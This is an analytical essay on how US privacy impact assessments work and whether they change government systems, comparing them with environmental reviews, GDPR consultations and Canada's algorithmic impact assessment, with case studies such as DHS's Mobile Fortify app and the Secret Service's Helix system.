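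In June 2021 GAO reported that 13 of 14 agencies did not know which non-federal facial recognition systems their employees were using, so they had not fully assessed the privacy risks. Because the agencies had neither built nor run these systems, there may have been no project plan or authorization to bring them to a privacy officer's attention.

The PTA helps with this problem only if someone fills it in. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, raised a more basic objection in its response to OMB's consultation on PIAs. It called the threshold step circular because an agency has to identify the risky systems before assessing their risk. It proposed replacing the PTA with a short risk assessment that would determine how much further analysis a system needs.

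The objection is fair for any form that asks an office to guess how risky its own system is. It is less so for Homeland Security's, because an office can say whether a database holds Social Security numbers without assessing any risk. The form also helped the department find systems it had been missing. Its main weakness is that someone has to recognize that there is a system to report, and an employee who uploads a photograph to an outside website probably won't.

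### ADVISE and the cost of retrofitting

The argument for early PIAs depends on changes becoming more expensive as a project goes on. The usual example is ADVISE, a data-mining tool that Homeland Security developed without assessing its privacy risks. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, GAO warned that if the department later used the tool in systems containing personal information, it might have to retrofit the missing controls repeatedly and at high cost.

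Because ADVISE was a tool that other systems could use, a late change might have to be made more than once. Suppose it lacked a log of which analyst had searched for which person. Programmers could have added the log once during development. If five offices each built a system on the finished tool, five teams might each have to add their own. In the simple model's made-up numbers, a change that costs 8 at the design stage would cost 40 in each of five systems, or 200 altogether. Each office would also decide separately whether to add the log, and some might not.

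GAO was warning about a risk, however, and Bamberger and Mulligan give no figure for what any retrofit cost, so ADVISE supports the claim that late changes cost more but doesn't show how much more. In the 2022 survey, nine agencies told GAO that starting PIAs early helps avoid harm to a system's cost and schedule, for instance by minimizing delays and work stoppages when privacy controls turn out to be missing. That is plausible, though again it comes from the people who run the PIAs. Late testing can still lead to changes. The State Department ordered its skimming tests two years after staff first discussed the problem, and it still changed the passport.

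The drawback of starting early is that less is known about the system. The benefits office can't assess how it will share data with another agency if neither has thought of sharing it yet. MITRE argues that PIAs should be ongoing processes that continue through a system's development and operation. OMB's rules already call for an early PIA and later updates, but 10 of the 24 agencies in GAO's survey said they only sometimes updated PIAs often enough. If an agency writes its PIA at the concept stage and never updates it, the PIA could fail to describe the system the agency actually builds.

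### Assessing AI products at the concept stage

For early assessments to become routine, people without privacy training will have to write many of them. Seventeen of the 24 agencies told GAO they had trouble hiring privacy staff, and 20 had trouble applying privacy requirements to new technologies such as AI. An experiment with AI practitioners tested whether a structured tool could make up for the missing expertise.

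Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) built *PRIVY*, a tool for people planning consumer AI products. The user describes a product that exists only as an idea, then lists how people might use it, including in ways the designer didn't intend. The user then works out what the AI must be able to do for these uses and what data it will need. The tool presents types of privacy risk, and the user rates how relevant and severe each one is and proposes ways to reduce it.

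The researchers first tried a prototype on 11 practitioners. One, who worked on an AI agent for customers, said the exercise showed how much the agent's abilities depended on sensitive user data. Another was reluctant to assume that users would do anything bad, and the tool supplied misuses to consider. Helping people notice problems like these is the simplest of the three ways an assessment can change a design.

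For the main experiment, the researchers made two versions with the same steps. One was a template in an ordinary online document, and the other used a large language model to suggest uses, risks and remedies. Twenty-four other practitioners, none of them privacy experts, each used one version, and 13 independent privacy experts judged the results. The experts rated the assessments from both versions as high quality, but they found the risks identified with the AI version more relevant, severe and accurate, and its remedies more effective and better suited to the risks.

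This is decent evidence that non-experts can write a useful assessment before there is a product, which counts against the claim that assessments have to wait for a finished design or a specialist. But every participant in the comparison used some version of Privy, so the experiment doesn't show how much Privy helped compared with an ordinary PIA form or no tool at all. The sample was also small, with only 24 people.

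More importantly, Lee and colleagues measured the quality of the assessments, not what anyone went on to build. Practitioners said the tool encouraged them to reflect on privacy and made them more confident in dealing with it. We can't infer from either effect whether a team would drop a profitable feature because of a risk it had identified. The participants could propose any remedy without having to persuade a manager or delay a launch.

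### Looking for a design change caused by a PIA

The most useful evidence would be an audit that follows a system from its first plan through its PIA to the finished product, but such audits are hard to find. For fiscal 2006, OMB asked inspectors general to rate system inventories, security authorizations and plans for fixing security weaknesses, while the agencies supplied the PIA figures. OMB's report the following year had a separate heading for the quality of the PIA process. Process quality is more relevant here than the number of PIAs, but an agency can run a good process without changing the system it had planned.

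In 2007, GAO compared Homeland Security's recent PIAs with those from two or three years before. The newer ones contained much more analysis of how design decisions affected privacy, because the department's guidance now required it. For example, officials had to explain why they needed to keep personal information for as long as they planned. Some of them may have found that they had no good reason and shortened the period. However, GAO did not check whether the systems themselves had become less intrusive.

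Academic work has also focused on how agencies carry out the duty. In *An Examination of the Privacy Impact Assessment*, Pandy (2013) used interviews and internal documents to compare the Postal Service with the Department of Veterans Affairs. The two agencies approached PIAs differently, and their approaches changed over time. Pandy attributes such differences to how organizations interpret a law internally, their administrative capacity, and their professional staff. This supports the view that the same duty can mean different things in different agencies, as it did at State and Homeland Security.

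In GAO's 2022 survey, one unnamed agency said that privacy impact assessments (PIAs) help it identify "needed system upgrades and changes", but the published account doesn't name any of the systems. In its 2024 response, MITRE asked OMB to share cases showing how a PIA could help an agency find and fix a specific vulnerability. Agencies had been writing PIAs for two decades by then, so if good examples were easy to find, someone would presumably have collected them. Agencies may also be reluctant to publicize problems with their first drafts.

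The best-documented change in GAO's 2007 report was to the passport card, which Homeland Security and State were still planning. Critics objected that someone could read the card's radio chip from up to 20 feet away. Homeland Security consulted its privacy office about which technology to use, and the department's policy office told GAO that this advice led to a decision not to store or transmit personal information on the chip. This testimony is better than most because the policy office was crediting another office and identified a specific change.

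But GAO credits the privacy office's advice and does not mention a PIA. Bamberger and Mulligan, writing at about the same time, noted that State had issued no PIA for the card. The privacy office may have owed some of its influence to its power to approve PIAs elsewhere in the department, which gave colleagues a reason to consult it. Still, in this case the people who changed the design did so by taking part in the discussion before the technology was chosen.

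## Publication and outside comment

Under Section 208, outsiders can rarely join the discussion as early as the privacy office did with the passport card. The section requires an agency to publish its finished PIA where practicable, but not to publish a draft or answer comments.

Suppose the benefits office plans to keep rejected applicants' files for ten years. If it publishes only the finished PIA, applicants may learn of this after the office has bought its database. If it publishes a draft, they can object while the office is still planning. If it also has to answer comments, someone in the office must explain in writing why two years wouldn't be enough, and may realize that two years is enough.

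Critics can still use a finished privacy impact assessment (PIA) to embarrass an agency into changing a running system, or to oppose the next system, but they need to apply more pressure once a system is running.

### Drafts and the Freedom of Information Act

In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of Homeland Security, was planning CAPPS II, a system for screening airline passengers for possible terrorists. The TSA published a notice describing the system on August 1 and took comments until September 30. EPIC wanted to read the system's PIA before commenting, so in August it requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone access to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. EPIC sued in early September.

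TSA had four versions of a draft PIA and refused to release any of them. It relied on an exemption for records that are both predecisional (written before the agency settled its policy) and deliberative (part of the internal discussion leading to a decision). In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Transportation Security Administration* (2004), Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the federal district court in Washington agreed that the drafts met both tests. She cited earlier rulings that the exemption exists because officials give franker advice when they don't have to work "in a fishbowl", and because a draft may mislead the public by giving reasons that the agency later drops.

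EPIC had a good argument against withholding the drafts entirely. The last draft was dated July 30, and TSA filed its public notice at 8:45 the next morning. The notice covered much of what a PIA has to cover, such as the purpose of the system and who would use the data, so TSA could hardly have been undecided on all of that the day before. TSA replied that the two documents were unrelated. It also argued that it could not release even the facts in the drafts, because choosing which facts to include reflected "subjective editorial judgment". Kollar-Kotelly rejected the second argument because it would apply to any fact in any document. She ordered TSA to look again for parts it could release, or to justify its refusal properly.

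The ruling came ten months after the comment deadline, so even a complete victory would have come too late for EPIC to use in its comments. TSA had already shelved CAPPS II by the time of the ruling, as Government Executive's *Judge requires disclosure of passenger-screening report* (2004) noted.

The case also shows a conflict between starting a PIA early and publishing it. TSA's first draft was dated November 2002, before the E-Government Act became law. TSA told the court that it had made no final decisions about the system's scope, use or architecture. The best time to write a PIA is before those decisions are made, but the lack of final decisions also made the drafts exempt from disclosure. An agency therefore has its strongest claim to secrecy when it could most easily act on outside comments.

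An agency that never finishes a PIA may never have to publish it. According to EPIC's *APA Comments*, internal FBI emails from 2012 indicated that the bureau had to conduct and publish a PIA for its license plate readers and that a draft existed. In 2014 EPIC requested every unpublished PIA and PTA the FBI had. The court in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* declined at one stage to order disclosure and gave the bureau another chance to justify withholding records. EPIC says the suit produced hundreds of pages but no PIA for face recognition or drones. The FBI may have withheld those PIAs or never written them, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

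### What comments changed in environmental reviews

NEPA has traditionally given outsiders a bigger role. Older rules, described in Department of Energy guidance, required an agency that published a draft EIS to request comments on it, including from federal agencies with relevant expertise. The final EIS contained a section responding to the comments. Researchers can therefore compare the draft with the final version and read the agency's explanation of what changed, which they can't do with most PIAs.

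Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, examined 108 EIS processes spanning 22 years. They report that comments led to substantive changes in 62 percent of cases, and to an entirely new preferred alternative in 11 percent. The preferred alternative is the option the agency favors, such as a particular route for a road. The study also gives these counts:

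| Change | Statements with the change | Agency credited comments |
|---|---|---|
| Modified the alternatives | 78 of 108 | 69 |
| Modified the mitigation plan | 45 of 108 | 45 |
| Selected a new preferred alternative | 21 of 104 | 21 |

The counts don't quite fit the headline figures. Comments changed the alternatives in 69 of 108 cases, or 64 percent, so the share with any substantive change should be at least that high, but the headline figure is 62 percent. The headline figure for a new first choice is 11 percent, but the count is 21 of 104, or 20 percent. The lower figure may count only options that were missing from the draft, but the abstract doesn't explain the difference. It seems safest to say that agencies credited comments with a substantive change in slightly more than 60 percent of cases, and with a new first choice in between 11 and 20 percent.

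A larger problem is that Stava and colleagues credited comments with a change when the agency itself gave comments as the reason. Agencies did so for all 45 changes to mitigation plans, but it is hard to believe that new engineering data or a tighter budget never played a part. An agency that might face a lawsuit over its EIS has good reason to show that it listened to comments. By the same test, the passport's lock would count as a result of comments, even though ICAO's recommendation may have mattered as much.

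An analysis of federal rulemaking avoids relying on agencies' explanations by comparing texts. *DOCKET* (2026) sampled 1,000 cases in which a public comment concerned a provision that the agency had changed or added before issuing its final rule. A language model sorted the cases:

- In 13.8 percent, the final rule adopted specific wording from the comment.
- In 15.8 percent, it addressed the commenter's concern in the agency's own words.
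- In 35.0 percent, the comment was on the same topic but showed no sign of influence.
- In 35.4 percent, the agency rejected the suggestion.

A human checker confirmed 80 percent of the labels in the first group. Since the sample left out unchanged provisions, the share of all comments that influence a rule is presumably lower. Shared wording doesn't prove influence, because an agency may have planned the same edit.

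These results are compatible with the much higher figure for environmental reviews. A project can attract thousands of comments and counts as changed if just one of them leads to a change, so most projects can change even if most comments have no effect.

Even after allowing generously for agencies describing themselves favorably, the environmental record is far better than anything available for PIAs. Comments can't be credited with all of this, because an EIS must also compare alternatives and opponents can challenge it in court. The changes were often modest. Agencies adjusted their alternatives or mitigation plans much more often than they picked a new preferred option, which fits Bamberger and Mulligan's expectation that comments on a well-developed plan produce marginal revisions. Stava and colleagues counted changes to decisions, not the environmental damage avoided. In an opinion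 piece about the study, Stava, Emerson and colleagues say that public input reduces unnecessary environmental impacts, which is plausible but goes beyond what the study measured.

The process they studied is also shrinking. The same piece describes a trend toward shorter comment periods, and Xuereb (2026) writes in *The Price of Speed* that the Supreme Court, the Trump administration and lawmakers of both parties curtailed NEPA in 2025.

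### Mobile Fortify

A recent case at the Department of Homeland Security shows how little an agency may have to publish when it introduces an intrusive tool. In May 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people by their faces. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of the department, developed the app.

Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* draws on the app's PTA to describe how it works. An agent photographs someone in the field, and the app looks for a match in a CBP system for verifying travelers. If it finds none, the agent can capture the person's fingerprints with the phone's camera and search another database. The app can return a name, a date of birth and possible citizenship status. CBP keeps the photographs and fingerprints for 15 years, even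 if there was no match or the person is a US citizen. ICE does not let people decline.

In the PTA, privacy officers from CBP and ICE found that Mobile Fortify was "privacy sensitive" and required a PIA. They also concluded that existing documents were sufficient, so ICE published no PIA specifically for the app. It relied on a 2019 PIA for the Enforcement Integrated Database, which holds records used in investigations and deportations.

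The groups that object to reusing the 2019 PIA for Mobile Fortify have much the better argument. As EPIC (2025) pointed out in a letter to the department that 24 other groups also signed, that PIA covered people under investigation or subject to removal. Agents can use Mobile Fortify on anyone they encounter, and scanning strangers on the street clearly creates the kind of new privacy risk that calls for a PIA under OMB's rules. Reusing a PIA can be reasonable in other cases, since privacy offices are short of staff and a new phone app that only displays records from a database the agency has already assessed may not need its own.

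Because the department relied on the old PIA, it also had nothing new to publish under section 208. The PTA described the app, but the statute doesn't require agencies to publish PTAs. Until then, the department had published PTAs or released them with redactions, and Mobile Fortify's was public by the time the groups wrote their letter on November 25. The groups used it to identify the 15-year retention period and the mismatch with the 2019 PIA.

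Eight days later, the department's privacy office reportedly ordered staff to label all future PTAs "draft", "pre-decisional" and "deliberative". According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of WIRED's reporting, the order was meant to prevent the department from releasing any PTA under FOIA. The timing suggests a connection with Mobile Fortify but doesn't prove one. In March 2026 WIRED reported that the department had removed several career privacy and records officials at CBP who objected that the orders were illegal.

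A label doesn't settle whether a record is exempt. In the ruling on the CAPPS II drafts, Kollar-Kotelly noted that a document can lose its protection if the agency adopts it as its position. A PTA concluding that an app needs no new PIA looks like a final decision on that question once agents are using the app. In 2021 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the government over some of the records in a suit involving the FBI, because the government had not shown that they were deliberative or that releasing them would cause foreseeable harm. A label chosen before the document is written can't establish either point. But someone has to sue to make this argument, and EPIC waited eleven months for its first ruling on CAPPS II.

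Mobile Fortify needed a second kind of assessment. OMB's rules on federal AI define a high-impact use as one whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety, and they require an AI impact assessment for it. In January 2026 the department listed Mobile Fortify as high-impact in its public inventory of AI uses. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) found that, about eight months after agents began using the app, ICE had not finished the assessment, identified the app's potential impacts, or set up a way for people to appeal a result. ICE had until April to meet the requirements.

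The inventory at least gave outsiders an official record of what was missing, but publication did not keep face recognition from spreading. In June 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app for checking people's immigration status. Some local police already had access to an ICE face recognition app, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026).

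Disclosure may have had some effect on Mobile Fortify, since the department might have gone further without it. But critics of the passport chip had a formal comment process, and the State Department needed other countries to accept its passports. Critics of Mobile Fortify could only write letters to a department that saw the app as part of a presidential priority. In the model's terms, publishing a document raises P only if the agency has reason to fear what its readers might do.

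### Fewer published assessments

Mobile Fortify was not the only system without a new PIA. In March 2026, FedScoop counted the PIAs in four sections of the DHS website and found 24 from 2024, eight from 2025 and none yet from 2026 (*DHS-built surveillance apparatus to surge in year ahead, documents show*, 2026).

The count covered only active PIAs, 217 in all, so it left out other categories and any PIA the department had since retired. Leaving out retired PIAs shouldn't have exaggerated the drop, because it is more likely to shrink the totals for earlier years. Government shutdowns in late 2025 and early 2026 may have delayed some documents, but they were too short to explain the two-thirds fall in 2025. A lack of new systems doesn't seem to explain it either. The department's inventory listed more than 200 active AI uses in January 2026, nearly 37 percent more than in July 2025, although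 not every AI use needs its own PIA.

A few PIAs have appeared since. FedScoop's *Secret Service reveals new surveillance system amid slowdown in privacy impact assessments* describes the most notable one, which was published in the summer of 2026 and covers Helix, a Secret Service system that combines video, face recognition and license plate data to watch for threats around places such as the White House. The department also approved PIAs for a CBP trade system in April and a TSA system for checking airline crews in June. ICE's page on a system for managing immigration bonds listed a January update, though it was unclear what had changed. The department retired four other PIAs over the same period. Helix was the year's only addition in the categories covering law enforcement, AI, cybersecurity and biometrics.

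The Helix PIA shows what a published assessment can and can't do. It acknowledges that cameras record members of the public on nearby streets and sidewalks, and that the risk of false matches "cannot be fully mitigated". It says the Secret Service runs face recognition only on "people of interest", but doesn't define the term precisely. People are unlikely to be able to see their own data, and they have no direct way to contest how the system uses it. The Secret Service calls these risks "partially mitigated", in part because the PIA itself notifies the public of the surveillance. That description is rather generous, because being told that false matches can happen does little to help someone who has been wrongly matched.

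Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the PIA was "valuable as a disclosure, but pretty weak as an actual check". He also considered Helix relatively modest for a surveillance system, with fairly short retention periods, and was more worried about systems that had no PIA. Awkwardly, a component that publishes a PIA gives critics more to work with than one that publishes nothing.

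The department says publicly that it conducts a PIA whenever it develops or buys technology that handles identifiable information. For Mobile Fortify, it said in the PTA that existing documents covered the app. It did not respond before publication to FedScoop's requests for comment in January and March. A Secret Service spokesperson said that Helix was not necessarily new and that the agency was "continually adapting, modernizing, and integrating new technology", but did not directly say when the agency had first used the system. If agents were already using Helix, its PIA came too late to inform the original design.

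In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (October 2026), Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the minimal transparency standards the Trump administration had set for AI.

### Reasons to keep an assessment private

Security is the most obvious reason to withhold an assessment. A PIA that gives the location and blind spots of every camera near the White House would help an attacker. Section 208 allows agencies to withhold assessments for security reasons, and other laws can make the decision hard to challenge. In a 2013 case, the court held that TSA could withhold "sensitive security information" and that district courts had no power to review that designation, according to the Department of Justice's *Elec. Privacy Info. Ctr. v. Transp. Sec. Admin*.

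Publishing a redacted PIA is usually better than publishing none. The Secret Service published one for Helix, a system that protects the president, so it is hard to see why a PIA for an app that agents use openly on the street would have to stay secret. The Helix PIA leaves out some details that an outsider would need to judge the safeguards, such as how the Secret Service will audit the system, but a reader can see that they are missing and ask for them.

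Companies that sell technology to the government also want to protect their trade secrets, and publication rules for AI developers raise the same concern. Judge Royce Lamberth drew a sensible line in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, a case about radiation from airport body scanners. He let the department withhold nearly everything it had claimed under FOIA's exemption for trade secrets, but ordered it to release two reports based on the government's own testing. A similar rule for impact assessments would protect a vendor's design while letting the public see how the product performed in tests, which is often more useful for judging harm.

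Defensive drafting is harder to deal with. Officials who expect hostile readers may leave a problem out of the document, or describe it so blandly that their own managers miss it. In the simple model, publication raises the penalty for admitting a problem and not fixing it, which encourages the agency to fix the problem but also to avoid admitting it.

The Homeland Security documents fit this worry to some extent. The Mobile Fortify PTA, a form written for internal reviewers, states plainly that people can't refuse a scan and that the government keeps citizens' photographs for 15 years. The Helix PIA, written for publication, repeatedly describes risks as partially mitigated. But two documents with different purposes prove little. Frank internal advice is also valuable only if someone acts on it, and the PTA's candor did not lead ICE to write a new PIA. Bamberger and Mulligan's psychological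 argument supports the opposite view, because people who have to explain themselves to an unfamiliar audience tend to think harder about objections. That argument is weaker when the audience is a privacy group with predictable objections.

An agency could instead publish its drafts together with the finished PIA. Outsiders would see the drafts too late to comment, but they could see what had changed, which is the evidence that research on PIAs most lacks. Staff may give less candid advice if they expect it to be disclosed at any point, an objection that Kollar-Kotelly quoted from the Supreme Court. An agency could reduce that risk by removing the writers' names from the drafts, or by publishing only a list of the changes and the reasons for them.

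Another option is to file the full assessment confidentially with a regulator and publish a redacted version. This protects security details and trade secrets, and lets staff be frank with at least one outside reader. Agencies send copies of their PIAs to OMB, which is a weak form of this, but OMB mostly counted them. A confidential filing can replace public scrutiny only if the regulator reads it, understands the system and has the power to object.

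## Who reviews an assessment and whether they can refuse it

Someone reviews nearly every impact assessment, but few assessments go to a regulator who can object to them. The reviewer may be a colleague of the author or an outsider who can stop the project.

| Reviewer | Example | If the reviewer objects |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own team | State Department officials planning the passport chip | They settle it among themselves |
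| An internal adviser | Homeland Security's civil rights office | The agency can decline the advice |
| An internal officer who must sign | The chief information officer who approves a PIA | The PIA stays unfinished unless the agency's head steps in |
| A central office | OMB, for PIAs | It can press the agency over its budget, but section 208 doesn't require its approval |
| An outside regulator | A European data protection authority | It can forbid the use of the data |

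The official who must sign a PIA has limited power to block a system. That official can't be the one buying the system, but both work for the same agency head, who can side with the buyer. Refusing to sign delays a system only if the agency waits for a PIA before using it. ICE monitored immigrants with ankle devices and face recognition apps for nearly 20 years without a PIA specific to that program, as EPIC (2024) told OMB. ICE maintained that an existing PIA for another system covered the program. EPIC says ICE faced no consequences, and it wants OMB to bar agencies from activating any system without a PIA. Under that rule, refusing to sign would block a system, although an official under pressure could still approve a poor PIA.

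Ontario went much further with environmental assessments. *Environmental Impact Assessment* (Ortolano and Shepherd, 1995) describes a system in which, at the time, the province's environment minister decided whether projects that needed a full assessment could go ahead. The minister usually referred controversial cases to an independent tribunal, which held public hearings and made the decision. The provincial Cabinet could still change or reverse it. That power seems reasonable, since somebody answerable to voters should be able to decide that a dam is worth the damage. But it is harder for a Cabinet to overrule a tribunal that has heard the evidence in public than to ignore written advice.

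### How specialists gained influence under NEPA

NEPA gives no reviewer a veto, yet many people inside and outside government think it changed how agencies work. Serge Taylor offered an explanation in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers.

Taylor's account starts with hiring. *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, gives the example of an agency that builds dams and mostly employs civil engineers. When the agency has to study a dam's effects on fish, it must hire fisheries scientists, who can do the study and probably also care about fish. They bring that concern into discussions that engineers used to have among themselves.

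Caring about fish doesn't give a junior biologist power over a senior engineer, so Taylor's account also depends on outsiders. Suppose the biologist finds that a dam will block a salmon run and proposes a fish ladder. If the engineer refuses, a fishing group can read about the problem in the impact statement and take it to court or to Congress. Once the biologist points this out, the engineer may accept the ladder to avoid a fight. The fishing group needs the biologist too, because it has neither the dam plans nor the money to study the river itself. In the simple model, the biologist raises w, the weight the agency gives to harm, and the fishing group raises P, the outside penalty.

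According to Bamberger and Mulligan, Taylor thought an environmental unit needed commitment to its task, autonomy, outside support and clear goals to be effective. Units without support have struggled in other countries. Ortolano and Shepherd write that in the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, the environmental agency tried to influence decisions that development ministries normally made, and the ministries obstructed the assessment program. In Kenya, the environmental unit could promote assessments only for private industrial projects with no connection to the ministries.

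Outside pressure may not be enough either. Shepherd and Ortolano (1997), in *Organizational change and environmental impact assessment*, studied Thailand's state electricity company, which adopted assessments earlier and more thoroughly than most organizations in developing countries. They found that pressure from the World Bank, the Thai government and concerned citizens explained only part of this, and they also examined the company's leadership and internal changes.

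Evidence from the Forest Service supports Taylor on the specialists more than on the people they were supposed to influence. Stern et al. (2010) compared what employees in different jobs thought NEPA was for. Members of the teams that do most of the daily work put more emphasis than their colleagues on reducing harm and avoiding lawsuits. The officers who usually make the final decision put the most emphasis on efficiency and the least on reducing harm. Forty years after NEPA became law, the specialists still had different priorities from the people they advised. The specialists may still have won some arguments, because an officer who cares mainly about efficiency may accept a change to avoid a lawsuit.

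A rival explanation, which Legal Planet attributes to the legal scholar Brad Karkkainen, doesn't depend on influential specialists. Agencies have a strong incentive to avoid writing a full EIS, and they can do this by reducing a project's harm until it no longer needs one. The requirement then changes the design even though nobody writes the EIS. It can also lead an agency to drop useful work, such as managing a forest to reduce the risk of fire. A two-page PIA takes too little effort to have either effect.

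Neither explanation implies that agencies often abandoned their plans. Ortolano and Shepherd concluded that environmental assessments had far less influence than their early supporters had hoped. The assessments usually produced suggestions for reducing harm and seldom changed a project's size or location. Few programs required anyone to carry out the suggestions, and few researchers had checked whether anyone did.

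Taylor's mechanism also depends on the specialists keeping their jobs. *We Need a U.S. Permitting Corps* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that six federal agencies cut permitting staff by 20 to 30 percent, depending on the agency and the job, between January 2025 and March 2026. The count included environmental protection specialists and staff who handle grants and contracts.

### The Council on Environmental Quality

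The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) is a small White House office that Congress created in NEPA. President Nixon put it in charge of impact statements by executive order in 1970, a role the law hadn't given it. OMB drafted the order with CEQ's input and didn't resist when CEQ sought the job.

According to the Clinton White House's *National Environmental Policy Act*, environmental groups at first pressed CEQ to judge every agency's impact statements, at a time when about 70 agencies came under the law. CEQ mainly wrote rules instead. Bamberger and Mulligan describe three sets of increasingly detailed guidelines, which CEQ backed up by working with agencies to make their practice consistent. In 1977 President Carter ordered CEQ to issue binding regulations. Under those regulations, an agency that objected to another agency's project could refer the dispute to CEQ, which could publish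 recommendations or take the matter to the president but could not veto the project.

The influence of the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) is hard to separate from that of the courts, which were enforcing NEPA during the same years. Bamberger and Mulligan report that agency employees credited both. In a study of NEPA's first 25 years, CEQ (1997) called the law a success that had made agencies take a hard look at the consequences of their actions. But CEQ was responsible for overseeing the law it was evaluating.

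CEQ's power to write binding rules rested on an order from President Carter. In November 2024 a panel of the D.C. Circuit concluded that CEQ had no authority to issue binding regulations. On the day he returned to office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Carter's order and told CEQ to propose rescinding its regulations. CEQ removed them that April. NEPA still requires impact statements, and CEQ still gives agencies guidance, but each agency now relies on its own procedures. An agency can keep those procedures strict, but if it weakens them, CEQ no longer has binding regulations to cite against it.

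### OMB's review of privacy assessments

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) took the central role for privacy impact assessments that it had let the Council on Environmental Quality have for environmental impact statements. Agencies send OMB these assessments along with their budget requests. Because OMB can recommend less money for a project, it doesn't need a formal veto to influence it.

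Under President Clinton, OMB had a chief counselor for privacy, Peter Swire, a political appointee with close ties to the White House. Swire considered OMB's review of agency proposals a critical point for setting privacy policy across the government. President George W. Bush did not keep the post after taking office in 2001, although advocacy groups asked him to. When Bamberger and Mulligan wrote in 2008, a policy analyst handled privacy at OMB. Without support from more senior people, that analyst had limited authority to challenge an agency that broke the rules.

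OMB also issued its guidance late, in September 2003, though agencies had to begin writing PIAs that April. Bamberger and Mulligan call this a seven-month delay, but by their own dates it was about five. OMB then encouraged agencies to wait until their budgets were final before publishing PIAs. This may have been because agencies normally keep budget requests confidential until the president sends them to Congress. But it meant that a privacy group might first read about a planned database after the government had settled its funding.

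OMB had the documents earlier and could have asked questions that outsiders could not. One analyst could hardly have done this for the hundreds of PIAs that agencies reported, and OMB had many other priorities. It probably had more leverage over agencies than CEQ did, because it reviewed their budgets, but it seems to have used less of it on privacy.

The lack of a senior official at OMB also weakened privacy officers at other agencies. When colleagues resist a change, a privacy officer can warn them that OMB will object, just as Taylor's biologist can mention the fishing group. Bamberger and Mulligan argue that officers could no longer use this argument once OMB had nobody senior who was likely to object. Most officers also could not report directly to Congress, because they were instructed to report to their own agency's inspector general. The first Homeland Security privacy officer was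 an exception.

### European regulators and the power to forbid

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, applies to companies as well as public bodies. Under Article 35, an organization must write a data protection impact assessment if its use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. If a high risk would remain despite the planned safeguards, Article 36 requires the organization to consult the national data protection authority before it starts using the data.

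The authority has up to eight weeks to respond, and can take six more if the case is complex. If it thinks the plan would break the law, for example because the organization hasn't done enough to reduce the risk, it must give written advice. It can also use its other powers, including banning the use of the data. The American system has no comparable reviewer who sees the plan in advance and can refuse it.

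In exchange, the public sees less. In *An Institutional View of AIAs*, a draft article about impact assessments for algorithms, Selbst (2021) points out that organizations don't have to publish even a summary of the European assessment, although official guidance recommends it. The system relies on cooperation between the organization and the regulator.

Its main weakness is that the organization decides whether a high risk remains. Suppose a supermarket chain wants to use face recognition to spot shoplifters. If it concludes that a high risk of false accusations would remain, it has to consult the authority and wait up to 14 weeks for an answer, which may be no. The chain can avoid this by adding safeguards, dropping the idea, or calling the same risk moderate, in which case the authority may never see the assessment.

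There doesn't seem to be a good Europe-wide count of these consultations or their results. A low count would be hard to interpret anyway, because companies could be improving their plans to avoid the procedure, as agencies do in Karkkainen's account of NEPA, or understating their risks. To find out, regulators would have to check the risk ratings in a sample of assessments from companies that never consulted them.

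### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada uses a score to decide how much review a system gets. A federal department that wants to automate decisions about people must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before production and again before the system goes live. Selbst describes it as a quick questionnaire of about 60 questions, mostly multiple choice. The resulting score puts the system at one of four impact levels. The government posts the written answers online, but they don't count toward the score.

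Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as issued in 2019, a system at level I needs no peer review. Levels II and III require at least one qualified reviewer, who may be a professor or a paid contractor, and level IV requires two. Publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal also meets the requirement. The reviewers only advise. The department's top civil servant can refuse approval at level III, and the Treasury Board, a Cabinet committee, can refuse it at level IV.

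A fixed list of questions should be harder to manipulate than a general judgment about whether a high risk remains. A department can't easily misstate what kind of data its system uses, but answers to other questions are easier to manipulate. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) examined a completed assessment of a tool for evaluating employee reviews. One question asked whether the stakes of the decision were very high and allowed only a yes or a no. The form contained little about why the system might produce bad results. The paper concluded that the Canadian process "may well function primarily as a bureaucratic rubber stamp".

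That is a strong conclusion to draw from one assessment, and it concerns the form rather than the peer review. A reviewer would find little to object to in the form alone, but might find much more by questioning the developers. The peer reviews would be better evidence, especially if departments reported what they changed in response.

### Independence and the 2025 staff cuts

If reviewers need power, they presumably also need some protection from the people they review. Stuart Shapiro, a public policy professor who once worked as an analyst at OMB, asked 48 current and former federal analysts when policymakers had listened to them. He reported in *Better Policy Analysis Makes for a Better World* (The Regulatory Review, 2016) that analysts' independence within their agencies was often crucial to whether they made a difference. The research turned up no politician telling analysts what to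 conclude. But analysts had more trouble getting a hearing on issues that attracted a lot of political attention, which are often the issues where an impact assessment would be most useful.

Independence also has drawbacks. *Structure and Process* (Shapiro, 2017) drew on interviews with 16 people who worked on cost-benefit analysis and 16 who worked on environmental assessment. More independent analysts were better able to challenge the decision their agency preferred, but agencies brought them in later, and their independence may have limited their long-term effect on the agency's culture. Taylor's biologist, by contrast, gains influence by working alongside the engineers. Shapiro's interviewees still clearly preferred independence, but that preference is weaker evidence than their account of the trade-off because they were describing their own working conditions.

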